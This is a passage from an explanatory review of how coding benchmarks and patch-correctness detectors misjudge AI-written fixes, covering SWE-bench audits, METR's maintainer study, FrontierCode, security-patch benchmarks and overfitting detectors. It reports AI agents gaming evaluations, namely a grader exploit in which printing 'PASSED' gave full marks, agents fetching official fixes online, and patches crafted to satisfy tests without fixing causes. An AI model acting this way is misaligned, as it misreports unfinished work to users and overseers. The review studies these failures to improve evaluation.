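In 49 of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was to make pylint's diagram tool take account of Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that uses a different name fails before any test runs. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the description did not specify. For example, a SymPy task describes one fault in a root-finding function, but its tests come from a pull request that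 fixed three faults.

OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Tasks whose tests reject correct work are bound to be common in such a group, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. If every other task were sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16.4% of the 500. The selection also made the audit poorly suited to finding tests that are too lenient, since a model tends to pass tasks with such tests.

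OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Within months it had audited that benchmark too and withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

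The agent review and the engineers differed most over low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The agent review judged these tests to be the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. Both figures are probably too low, because the initial filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and lenient tests don't cause failures. When Yu, Cao and colleagues applied SWE-ABS to 150 Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed, 97 of the tasks (64.7%) had a passing patch that failed the stronger tests. This criterion is much easier to meet than the reviewers', since one rejected patch is enough.

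### Checking false rejection by running the patches

The OpenAI audits relied on expert reading. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) added a check that runs code. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and reproduction tests and judged whether a reasonable, correct fix could fail those tests. On 206 tasks with known answers, they flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the rest. They also flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 Pro tasks (35%).

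One flagged task is to stop Django from crashing when a date form receives an enormous year. The test requires the form to return exactly the text "0-0-0", which does not appear in the issue. A patch that returns the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

For the flagged Verified tasks, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests only where they required something the issue had left open. They then re-ran 2,186 patches that had failed the reproduction tests but no regression test, all from the top 30 submissions, and 1,331 (61%) now passed. Counting these as resolved would add between 33 and 60 tasks to each submission's score, or up to 12 percentage points.

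Looser tests let more patches pass, right or wrong, so Aggarwal and Hu also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Of the 417 patches that had failed these tests, 120 (29%) then passed, most of them on five tasks. On four of those five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the loosened tests were accepting overfitting patches. Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat their score increases as upper limits.

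The increases are about as large as the losses that SWE-ABS found, which averaged 73 tasks per submission. The two errors may therefore partly cancel, leaving a leaderboard score closer to the truth than either study alone suggests. Anyone who wants to use the accepted patches still has to deal with the wrong ones, even if the benchmark also rejected many correct patches.

### Getting both kinds of error down

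A better suite has to both accept correct patches and reject wrong ones. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures how well tests written by models do this, using 619 tasks and 82,579 candidate patches. Wu and colleagues report that the best set-up reproduced the bug properly on 59.29% of the tasks, but its tests also accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one on only 9.21%. The labels marking patches as correct or wrong come from the original benchmarks' tests, so they inherit the mistakes described above.

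In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the most thorough repair so far, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) fixed 391 of the 731 Pro tasks and discarded 89. The largest group, 247 tasks, had faults in the grading software or its environment, including another log reader that misassigned or dropped failed tests. The original grader also ran inside the agent's workspace, so an agent that changed no source code could get full marks by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". The new version applies each patch to a fresh copy of the project before testing it.

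Another 141 tasks had tests that checked requirements the instructions didn't state. Engineers usually fixed these by adding the missing details to the instructions. If an edit came out of the engineers' review, a second engineer then had to solve the revised task and pass its tests. This engineer had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch.

The team treated lenient tests differently. It discarded 33 of the 34 tasks classed as having insufficient tests, because its engineers did not write new tests. In one of these tasks, the tests covered only the error handling of a new cache, so code that never stored or returned anything would pass. Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks.

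## Expert review of patches that had passed

Better tests can expose a fault only if someone thinks to check for it. Maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project, can reject a patch for a fault that no test covers. They also reject patches for other reasons, such as clumsy code, so a rejection is evidence of overfitting only when the reviewer found that the patch behaves incorrectly.

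### METR's maintainer study

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which maintainers reviewed patches written for SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

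The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them only for a side check.

METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood before the fix and asked the maintainers to accept it or request changes, as they normally would. The maintainers could not run the project's automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests and removed leftover debugging files from the patches, both of which favoured the agents.

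The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written reference patches that the projects had merged years before. METR did not tell them who had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, although on average they rated them 90% of the way to being mergeable. Reviewers evidently disagree about the final details, so METR divided the acceptance rate for AI patches by 0.68 to adjust for this.

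| | Passed the benchmark's tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 58% of tasks | 23% of tasks | 34.9 points |
| Adjusted for the 68% | 58% of tasks | 33% of tasks | 24.2 points |

The approximate rates in the table follow from the two gaps METR reports. If the maintainers accepted a share *m* of the patches, the adjustment narrows the gap by *m*/0.68 − *m*. The gap narrowed by 10.7 points, so *m* is about 23%.

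The maintainers rejected about 60% of the patches that had passed the tests. After the adjustment, the shortfall is about 42%. METR summarizes the result by saying that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged.

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that the maintainers turn down good AI patches as often as they turned down human ones. The 68% also comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be between 54% and 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. But METR also counted every patch that the maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to mergeable, a measure that depends less on the last details of a review, and the unadjusted gap was still 23.8 points.

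### Rejections for style and rejections for faults

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. "Core functionality" meant that the patch did not resolve the issue or had bugs, and "breaks other code" meant that it broke unrelated code. Patches with either problem are overfitting patches. "Code quality" meant that the code was too long, ignored the project's conventions or was otherwise badly written, so a patch rejected for this reason may be correct.

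The two standards can give opposite results for the leap-year function. A patch that listed all 194 leap years from 1601 to 2400 would be correct for every year in that range, but almost any maintainer would reject it. Patch B gets 2000 wrong, but it is one tidy line that a tired reviewer might accept.

METR published the breakdown of rejection reasons as a chart, without counts. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style. The reasons also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks that had previously failed the tests now failed only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the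 Anthropic models'.

The 60% rejection rate therefore does not measure overfitting alone. As a rough comparison, the strengthened tests in SWE-ABS rejected 19.8% of passing patches from a later and larger group of agents. If the same share of METR's patches were wrong, about a third of the rejections would be due to faults and most of the rest to style.

The maintainers judged whether the patches worked by reading the code, which is weaker evidence than a failing test. Even experts are uncertain when they judge patches this way, and developers disagreed over 38% of the older tools' patches. Maintainers can also accept a wrong patch, and some faults are found only after merging.

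### What METR's figures leave open

Each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR does not see the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and expects that better prompting could remove many of the style problems. It is much less clear that prompting would remove the functional problems, since the agent had no sign that anything was wrong.

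METR found that maintainer acceptance had risen 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among only the models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. With errors this large, the study can't show whether the gap between acceptance and test score was growing or shrinking. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the study also can't show how large the gap is for models from late 2026.

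The adjusted gap also varied by project. It was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the data can't separate the project's standards from the reviewer's strictness. The maintainers may also have recognised some old fixes, or guessed from the style that a model had written a patch.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that had failed the benchmark's tests. To check this, it had them review the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. This supports the assumption only weakly, because METR did not choose the patches at random and a result of 1 in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 23% of the benchmark's tasks as having overly strict tests, which is reason to expect valid patches for more than one issue. Counting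 correct patches that the tests had rejected would raise the maintainers' acceptance rate and narrow the gap.

METR also used both standards to estimate the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. METR considers the individual estimates unstable because few SWE-bench tasks are very short or very long, but it is confident that the tests give a much higher figure.

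### FrontierCode and the merge standard

Maintainers would have to repeat a review like METR's for every new model. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, instead pays maintainers to write down in advance what they would require of a patch. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the 150 tasks in the first version of the resulting benchmark, spending about 40 hours on each. A solution passes if it meets every "blocker", a criterion whose violation would make a maintainer refuse the change outright.

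According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines held-out tests with a maintainer-written rubric that also covers regressions, a clean build, style and the project's conventions. A standard like this measures whether a project would want to merge and maintain the code, so the code must behave correctly and other people must be able to understand and change it later.

In October 2026 Cognition released a harder version, described in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), with tasks from 55% more repositories. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. The new version also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the instructions don't state but an agent should infer from them and the existing code. In one kind of task, the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code, and the same bug exists in a parallel part. An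 agent that repairs only the part named in the prompt has written an incomplete fix, much like patch A.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
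| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The weaker models' scores fell far more than those of the two leaders. Both the tasks and the grading criteria changed, so the table can't show how much of the drop comes from stricter grading and how much from harder tasks.

Claude Fable 5.2 raised the best score to 49.1% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This is a weighted total of rubric points, and a solution that fails any blocker gets zero, so the score does not measure the share of patches that maintainers would merge. If 60% of solutions cleared every blocker and those solutions earned 80% of the points on average, the score would be 48%. Since no solution can earn more than 100%, at least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's solutions must have cleared every blocker.

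The overfitting rate as other studies measure it could be higher than even that 50.9%, because the 50.9% is a share of all solutions, including those that would fail an ordinary test suite. The two measures also differ because some blockers concern design rather than wrong behavior. Calculating an overfitting rate would require the number of solutions that passed the functional tests and, among those, the number that a maintainer found to behave wrongly.

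Cognition also found problems in the human fixes. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the project's merged change, up from 60% in the first version, and Cognition's reviews of the merged changes often found subtle edge cases. In one case, an auditing agent found a security hole in the project's own code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. A study that assumes the merged fix is correct would have missed these faults.

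Cognition has a commercial interest in FrontierCode's results. Low scores support its argument that models need a product like Devin around them, and Devin runs models from the companies Cognition ranks. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) features a senior Cognition researcher who has tested nearly every Claude model inside Devin. None of this shows that the scores are wrong. Independent maintainers wrote the criteria, but Cognition chose the tasks and made the measurement behind its claim that FrontierCode accepts 81% fewer bad solutions than SWE-Bench Pro.

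### Security fixes and the missing crash

Security patches warrant especially close review because the obvious test can accept a wrong fix. The evidence for a vulnerability, a bug that an attacker can exploit, is often a proof of concept, an input that makes the program crash. Running that input again shows only whether the program still crashes, so a patch can pass by making the program refuse valid input or skip the feature altogether. Similarly, the libtiff scripts accepted GenProg's patches whenever the program exited normally.

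*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) illustrates the problem with a bug in PHP's `range()` function, which builds a list of values between two endpoints. To check whether both endpoints were strings, the code added up PHP's internal numbers for their types. A decimal number and an array give the same total as two strings, so `range(9.9, [])` made PHP read an array as text and crash.

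PHP's developers replaced the sum with a direct check of the types. A more defensive patch raises an error whenever either endpoint is not a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But PHP is meant to accept mixed types, as in `range(9.9, '0')`, by converting the string to a number, and the defensive patch rejects them. Only the test the developers added with their fix catches this regression.

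Scores based on crashes can therefore be very high. *SEC-bench*, a benchmark of 300 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, provides one crashing input per task. According to *PatchBench* (2026), OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol passes 97.3% of the tasks under the original checks, with at most $5 to spend on each. *PatchBench* warns that the agent may remember the published fixes, or may only have suppressed the crash that the provided input triggers.

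### Crashes in the Linux kernel

Shehada, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair*, looked at what such patches contain. Their test system, RGym, covers 143 memory bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Google's automatic tester Syzkaller had found each bug and produced a small program that triggers it. RGym builds the patched kernel and runs that program repeatedly for ten minutes on 26 virtual machines. A patch passes if none of the machines crashes.

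By this measure, GPT-5 fixed 43.4% of the bugs in a single attempt, and GPT-4o fixed 37.8% in up to three attempts. Shehada and colleagues then read 31 randomly chosen GPT-4o patches and compared them with the developers' fixes.

| Verdict | Patches | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibly correct | 10 | Same logic as the developers' fix |
| Helpful | 7 | Changes the right functions but does not properly address the cause |
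| Wrong | 14 | Stops the crash but has little or nothing in common with the fix |

The 14 wrong patches are 45% of the sample of 31, though with so few patches the true share could be from about 29% to 62%. The "helpful" patches also fail to address the cause properly. If they count as overfitting, the total rises to 21 patches, or 68%.

However, the criterion for "wrong" is loose. Shehada and colleagues judged patches by their similarity to the developers' fix and did not show a failing input for each of the 14. They also say that reading alone could not establish whether any patch was fully correct. They did not inspect the patches from GPT-5.

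CrashFixer, an earlier and more elaborate system that Mathai and colleagues presented in 2025, had a similar mix of correct and incorrect patches. It proposes causes for a crash and refines them into patches. Shehada and colleagues quote results in which it used Gemini 2.5 Pro and stopped the crash for 65.6% of bugs, at $21.62 per bug, with the advantage of being told which files to change. Its developers judged 51.9% of the patches they inspected to be wrong, 15.2% helpful and 32.9% plausibly correct. If those proportions held for every bug it passed, CrashFixer properly fixed about 22% of the bugs.

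A wrong patch can also avoid a crash by luck, because about a third of the RGym bugs have trigger programs that do not crash the kernel every time. If a bug causes a crash in 10% of ten-minute runs, a useless patch passes one run 90% of the time but passes 26 runs only about 6% of the time. kGym, an earlier benchmark, used a single virtual machine and reported a pass rate of 5.38%. The same approach had a pass rate of 1.4% in RGym's stricter tests on its own set of bugs. Shehada and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the unreliable triggers.

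### Developers' tests as a judge of security patches

In October 2026 the trade news site Help Net Security reported that a third of the patches that stopped a crash failed the maintainers' own tests (Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*). The figure comes from the paper by Le, Shi and Xing that contains the PHP example. They collected 112 past bugs (62 in Go, 25 in C or C++ and 25 in Rust) from 84 projects. For each bug they had an input that triggered it, the project's existing tests and the tests the developers added with their fix.

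The agent received a description of the bug and instructions for building and testing the project, but not the triggering input or the developers' new tests. After it finished, the researchers ran each triggering input ten times, then the existing tests, then the new ones.

| Model | Stopped the crash | Of these, passed the developers' tests | Of these, failed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 87 of 112 | 49 | 38 (43.7%) |
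| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 of 112 | 54 | 41 (43.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 of 112 | 68 | 33 (32.7%) |

This percentage is calculated from the patches that stopped the crash, a few of which may have failed the project's existing tests. Only six of Opus 4.7's patches failed those tests, so between 28% and 33% of its patches that stopped the crash and passed the existing tests failed the developers' new tests. Existing test suites did very little to distinguish good fixes from bad ones.

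For the Go bugs, showing the Sonnet 4.0 agent the triggering input as a short, readable program raised the share of crash-stopping patches that failed the developers' tests from about 40% to 49%. The agent stopped 59 crashes with the input and 43 without it, but the number of patches that passed the developers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. As with the refinement loops that Ahmed and colleagues studied, most of the additional patches that passed one check failed another set of tests. Le, Shi and Xing ran each condition only once, however, so a difference of a few patches could be chance.

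Giving the agent a crashing input in binary form had no such effect. For the C and C++ bugs, its patches stopped the same number of crashes with the input as without it, and the same number passed the developers' tests. The bug descriptions already contained a trace showing where the program failed, and the agent could learn little more from raw bytes.

No one checked whether each of the 33 failing Opus 4.7 patches was wrong. The developers' tests reflect what the project's maintainers wanted, but like SWE-bench's tests, they can be too strict or too lenient. Le, Shi and Xing left out bugs whose fixes came without useful tests, so their projects are probably better maintained than most. Some of the fixes may also have been in the models' training data.

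The scoring software could also produce scores that were too high or too low. In a separate run, Claude Code searched the web for a bug in a Go compression library and fetched the official fix within its first four actions. In another, an agent fixed a web framework correctly but added a test that clashed with the developers' changes to the same file, so the benchmark recorded a failure. Such clashes affected up to about 32% of cases in one complete run. For their main experiments, the researchers blocked web searches, removed the project history and restored the test files before grading.

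They call a patch that stops the crash but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. That seems too strong as a general rule. The defensive PHP patch does prevent the crash, though it also rejects some valid calls, and many administrators would accept that for a few days if attackers were already exploiting the vulnerability. The description fits better when a patch blocks one input but leaves the vulnerability open to others, because the maintainers then close the report and stop looking.

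### 1Password's six vulnerabilities

The password-manager company 1Password tested newer models on vulnerabilities that were unlikely to be in their training data. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (2026), Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet chose six vulnerabilities that became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026. They affected Google Chrome, the Linux kernel, the mail server Exim, the message broker Apache ActiveMQ, the Java framework Spring AI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each official fix made non-trivial changes across several files, functions or code paths.

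Mierczuk and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches in a single attempt, with the option to revise using a validator's output, or with freedom to explore. They also varied the prompts by changing the simulated developer's writing style, the instructions, the tool output, and how complete and accurate the information was. Varying the accuracy matters because real bug reports are often partly wrong.

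A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the vulnerability and made no erroneous change to the program's behaviour. Both models had low success rates across all conditions combined. Mierczuk and colleagues had expected the models to leave a vulnerability unfixed or create a new one more than 30% of the time, and they write that the results exceeded their expectations "in concerning ways".

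Some patches fixed only part of the vulnerable code. Others added a fragile check that satisfied the tests without fixing the cause. Still others introduced regressions by subtly changing what the program did for ordinary users. These failures match those in the PHP and kernel studies, although the models here were newer and the bugs were too recent for the models to have memorised the fixes.

Language models did most of the grading. The model that wrote a patch graded it in a fresh session, the other model graded it too, and the researchers averaged the two results. People reviewed cases where the models disagreed, so they would not have seen a mistake that both models made, whether it was passing a bad patch or failing a good one. The researchers excluded runs in which a model tried to look up the official fix, because cheating tended to raise the success rate.

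Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair pipelines are currently more likely to change behaviour, add vulnerabilities or hide existing ones than to fix known ones. That conclusion is too broad for a study of six vulnerabilities, chosen because they were serious and complicated to fix. Repeated runs improve the estimate for those six but provide little information about the simpler vulnerabilities that the selection left out. The study was the first project of 1Password's new security research team and launched its own testing tool, so the company stood to gain from a striking result.

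## Trials of tools that try to detect overfitting patches

Expert review is slow, so researchers have spent about a decade building detectors, which are programs that judge whether a patch that passed its tests is correct. A detector can fail by keeping a wrong patch or by rejecting a correct one. Some detectors compare the patch with the developers' fix, so they can audit past results but can't be used on a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

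### Tests generated from the reference patch

A detector that has the developers' fix can run its generated tests on the fixed program to get the expected results, as PatchDiff does. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* applied this method to 638 patches that 14 repair tools had written for Defects4J bugs, using about 4.5 million generated tests. The tests caught 274 (72%) of the 381 patches that earlier researchers had labelled as incorrect.

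The generated tests that Le and colleagues used caught a much smaller share of wrong patches, but Wu and colleagues point out that the two studies used different patches, labels and time limits. On the same 381 patches, an older tool called DiffTGen caught 143. One likely reason it caught fewer is that DiffTGen compares only output values, while the newer method also counts an unexpected error or a run that never finishes as a difference.

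Three of the method's six false alarms arose because the human patch contained an optimisation or a flaw. The labels used to score detectors also have flaws. Three repair tools produced the same patch for one bug in a charting library, but one tool's builders labelled it correct, another's labelled it overfitting, and the third's labelled it unknown. Outside reviewers called it overfitting. After an email discussion, the builders of two of the tools agreed that it was correct.

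### Checking for crashes

The detector Opad runs a patched program on generated inputs and rejects the patch if the program crashes or accesses memory illegally. It needs no reference patch because such behavior is almost always a mistake. In its original trial on C programs, Opad rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches (75%), according to Wu and colleagues. Yet building it into the repair tool SPR led to only one more correctly repaired bug. Like the stronger tests that Qi and colleagues gave GenProg, Opad removed wrong patches but could not supply correct ones.

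Opad's success also depended on the programming language. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2017) adapted it to Java, where it caught none of 110 wrong patches. With up to 50 generated tests per patch instead of 20, it caught three. Java already prevents most illegal memory accesses, and a wrong patch often returns a wrong answer without crashing. Patches A and B for the leap-year function would both pass a check for crashes and illegal memory accesses.

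### Comparing runs before and after the patch

Xiong and colleagues built their own detector, PATCH-SIM, on the assumption that a correct patch changes little in the runs of passing tests and much more in the runs of failing ones. It records the sequence of statements that each test executes before and after the patch, then calculates a distance between the two sequences:

distance = 1 − *L*/*M*.

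Here *L* is the length of the longest series of statements that occurs in both sequences in the same order, and *M* is the length of the longer sequence. If a test ran ten statements before the patch and only the first two of them afterwards, the distance is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. PATCH-SIM rejects a patch if the largest distance among the passing tests is at least 0.25 or at least the average distance for the failing tests.

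One patch in the trial made a chart-drawing function return before drawing anything. The test that had failed and a test that had already passed checked only that no error occurred, so both passed with the patch. PATCH-SIM can reject the patch because it makes the second test skip the drawing code that the test used to run.

The existing tests may not reach the faulty behaviour, so PATCH-SIM also generates new inputs. It has no correct outputs for them, so it treats an input as failing if its run on the unpatched program resembles that of a failing test, and as passing if it resembles that of a passing test. These inputs helped only a little, raising the number of wrong patches removed from 54 to 62 of 110 (56%).

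It also kept all 29 correct patches in the sample, but it rejected 16 (8.2%) of the 194 developer-written patches that Xiong and colleagues tried it on. A detector with that error rate would still keep 29 out of 29 correct patches about 8% of the time, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the tool rarely rejects correct patches. Ten of the 16 rejected patches hardly changed what the passing tests did but reached the same result through different statements, for example by calling another method that does the same job.

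PATCH-SIM did less well in a later trial. In *Attention*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested it on patches from a different repair tool, PraPR. Among the patches it could process, PATCH-SIM rejected 210 of the 493 wrong ones (43%) and 3 of the 10 correct ones.

### Classifiers trained on the text of patches

Other detectors learn from patches that people have labelled. *ComPass* uses BERT, an early language model. The model first learned to represent code similarly before and after changes that preserve its behaviour, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. It was then trained on pairs of buggy and patched code to predict whether the patch was correct. It labelled 88.35% of 2,274 patches correctly.

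However, developers wrote 965 of the 1,169 correct patches in that set, while repair tools generated all 1,105 wrong ones. A classifier that could only tell human patches from machine-written ones would label 2,070 of the 2,274 patches correctly if it called every human patch correct and every other patch wrong. That is 91%, which is better than ComPass. ComPass's score could therefore come from making the same distinction, though this comparison doesn't show that it does.

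The researchers also randomly split the patches into training and test sets, so patches from the same project could appear in both sets. When they held out all the patches from one project, Chart, accuracy on those patches was 81%.

In one case, ComPass wrongly accepted a patch that added a check for a missing value just after an existing check had already handled that case, so the new code could never run. The added check looked like a sensible precaution, and a classifier that uses only the text of the code cannot directly detect that it does nothing.

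The same trial used GPT-3.5 as a judge, which was 62.14% accurate. This is poor evidence about language models as judges because the model is old and its prompt required it to set a field named `is_overfitting` to 0 for overfitting patches and 1 for genuine ones, the reverse of what the name suggests.

### Accuracy when correct patches are rare

PraPR tries every patch in its search space instead of stopping at the first one that passes. Yang and colleagues ran it on Defects4J and obtained 1,988 plausible patches. Two people compared each patch with the developers' fix, and a third helped settle disagreements. They judged 83 patches correct and 1,905 overfitting.

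A detector that rejects 90% of wrong patches and keeps 80% of correct ones would keep about 66 correct patches and 190 wrong ones from this set, so only 26% of the patches that reach a developer would be correct. Its accuracy would be 89.6%, which is lower than the 95.8% a program would get by rejecting every patch.

The table applies the same hypothetical detector to three other sets of patches. Williams and colleagues assembled two realistic sets, one from ten older tools and one from the language model RepairLLaMA. Yang and colleagues deliberately balanced the last set.

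| Set | Correct / wrong patches | Kept by the detector (correct / wrong) | Share of kept patches that are correct | Detector's accuracy | Accuracy of rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PraPR | 83 / 1,905 | 66 / 190 | 26% | 90% | 96% |
| Ten older tools | 129 / 690 | 103 / 69 | 60% | 88% | 84% |
| RepairLLaMA | 63 / 107 | 50 / 11 | 82% | 86% | 63% |
| Balanced | 271 / 271 | 217 / 27 | 89% | 85% | 50% |

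The detector is most accurate on the PraPR patches, but its output is least useful there because the set contains so many wrong patches that even a small error rate lets many through, as the formula in the theory section shows. For even half of the PraPR patches it keeps to be correct, the detector would have to reject 96.5% of the wrong patches while still keeping 80% of the correct ones.

Researchers often train and test detectors on balanced sets because correct patches are scarce. *APPT* (2023) describes a collection in which 63,393 of 64,293 tool-written patches (98.6%) were overfitting. Human fixes from 1,000 Java projects made up the shortage of correct patches. Scores on such a set are a poor guide to how a detector will perform on the unfiltered output of a repair tool.

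The PraPR patches also showed that some detectors had relied on patterns in the patches of earlier tools. Some assumed that correct patches resemble the buggy code more closely than wrong ones do, which was not true of the PraPR patches. Trained classifiers did worse than on the older sets. Detectors that ran the program held up better overall, but they did worse on patches with more complicated changes.

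### Counting repaired bugs

A detector that removes hundreds of wrong patches can still do harm if it also removes the only correct patch for a bug. Song and Oh (2025), in *Enhancing APR with PRISM*, therefore measured how filtering changed the number of bugs repaired. They used four detectors to filter the ranked lists of patches that the repair tool TBar produces.

| Filter | Bugs with a correct patch ranked first | Bugs with a correct patch anywhere in the list | Patches to review up to the first correct one, all bugs |
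|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 37 | 142 |
| PATCH-SIM | 22 | 28 | 84 |
| ODS | 13 | 15 | 29 |
| Shibboleth | 25 | 37 | 126 |
| PRISM | 32 | 37 | 96 |

ODS, a classifier based on features of the code's text, reduced the reviewing by 80% but also removed more than half of the repairs. PRISM, Song and Oh's own detector, was the only one that increased the number of bugs whose top-ranked patch was correct, which it can do by removing a wrong patch ranked above the correct one.

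PRISM analyses how a patch changes a program's behaviour without running the old or new code. It follows the possible paths through both versions and records changes such as "removes a possible crash" or "makes the function always return the same value". A learning algorithm then combines 66 such features into a logical formula that describes correct patches. The algorithm looks for a formula that rejects as many wrong patches in the training data as possible while accepting a chosen share of the correct ones.

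Two patches show why a patch's behaviour is more informative than its text. Both change the condition `!= null` to `== null`, where `null` means a missing value. In the first program, the function stopped early when its data existed and crashed when the data was missing, so the change repairs it. In the second, the original condition ran a calculation only when the data existed. After the change, the function crashes when the data is missing and returns nothing when it exists. ODS, PATCH-SIM and Shibboleth all rejected the first patch, which was the only correct one TBar had found for that bug.

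Across ten repair tools, the number of correct patches ranked first fell from 176 to 127 with PATCH-SIM and rose to 185 with PRISM. A bug counts once for each tool that repaired it. PRISM also cut the number of patches to review before the first correct one from 609 to 537. PRISM's own developers measured these modest gains.

### Five detectors against random choice

Williams and colleagues ran the most demanding independent comparison in March 2026. They used the two realistic sets in the table above, in which the tools had worked under consistent conditions and nobody had added human patches. They chose six detectors that need no reference patch:

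- MIPI and a tool that measures "naturalness", roughly how predictable the code looks, both of which examine the code without running it
- Invalidator and FIXCHECK, which run the patched program
- LLM4PatchCorrect, which uses the language model StarCoder-7B, and an older trained classifier by Tian and colleagues

MIPI crashed on more than half of the older tools' patches, so Williams and colleagues left it out of the main comparison. That left 798 patches that all the others could process, of which 127 (16%) were correct.

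| Detector | Correct patches kept | Wrong patches rejected | Share of kept patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PatchCorrect | 45% | 87% | 40% |
| Invalidator | 92% | 35% | 21% |
| Naturalness tool | 54% | 49% | 17% |
| Tian classifier | 27% | 71% | about 15% |

The last two detectors barely improved the developer's list of patches. Invalidator kept nearly every correct patch but let through two thirds of the wrong ones, and took about three minutes per patch. The earlier test in *Invalidator* (2023) used easier data, with developers' patches added to bring the number of correct patches to 469 out of 1,028. LLM4PatchCorrect did best overall, with 80% accuracy, but a program that labelled every patch incorrect would have scored 84%.

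On the RepairLLaMA patches, no detector was reliably better than guessing on the measure Williams and colleagues consider most robust, which accounts for both kinds of error. The naturalness tool rejected only 23% of the wrong patches. Williams and colleagues suggest that code from a language model tends to look natural whether or not it is right, which would make this kind of detector less useful as language models replace older repair tools.

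They then asked how many patches a developer would have to read to find a correct one. As a baseline, they calculated how many randomly chosen patches give a 95% or 85% chance of including a correct patch. This comparison covers the 45 bugs for which the older tools had produced at least one correct patch.

| Method | Bugs where random choice (95%) did at least as well | Mean number of patches to read |
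|---|---|---|
| Naturalness tool | 32 of 45 | 8.53 |
| LLM4PatchCorrect | 34 of 45 | 10.36 |
| Invalidator | 37 of 45 | 8.62 |
| Tian classifier | 38 of 45 | 11.31 |
| FIXCHECK | 43 of 45 | 11.29 |
| Random choice, 95% | | 9.02 |
| Random choice, 85% | | 7.42 |

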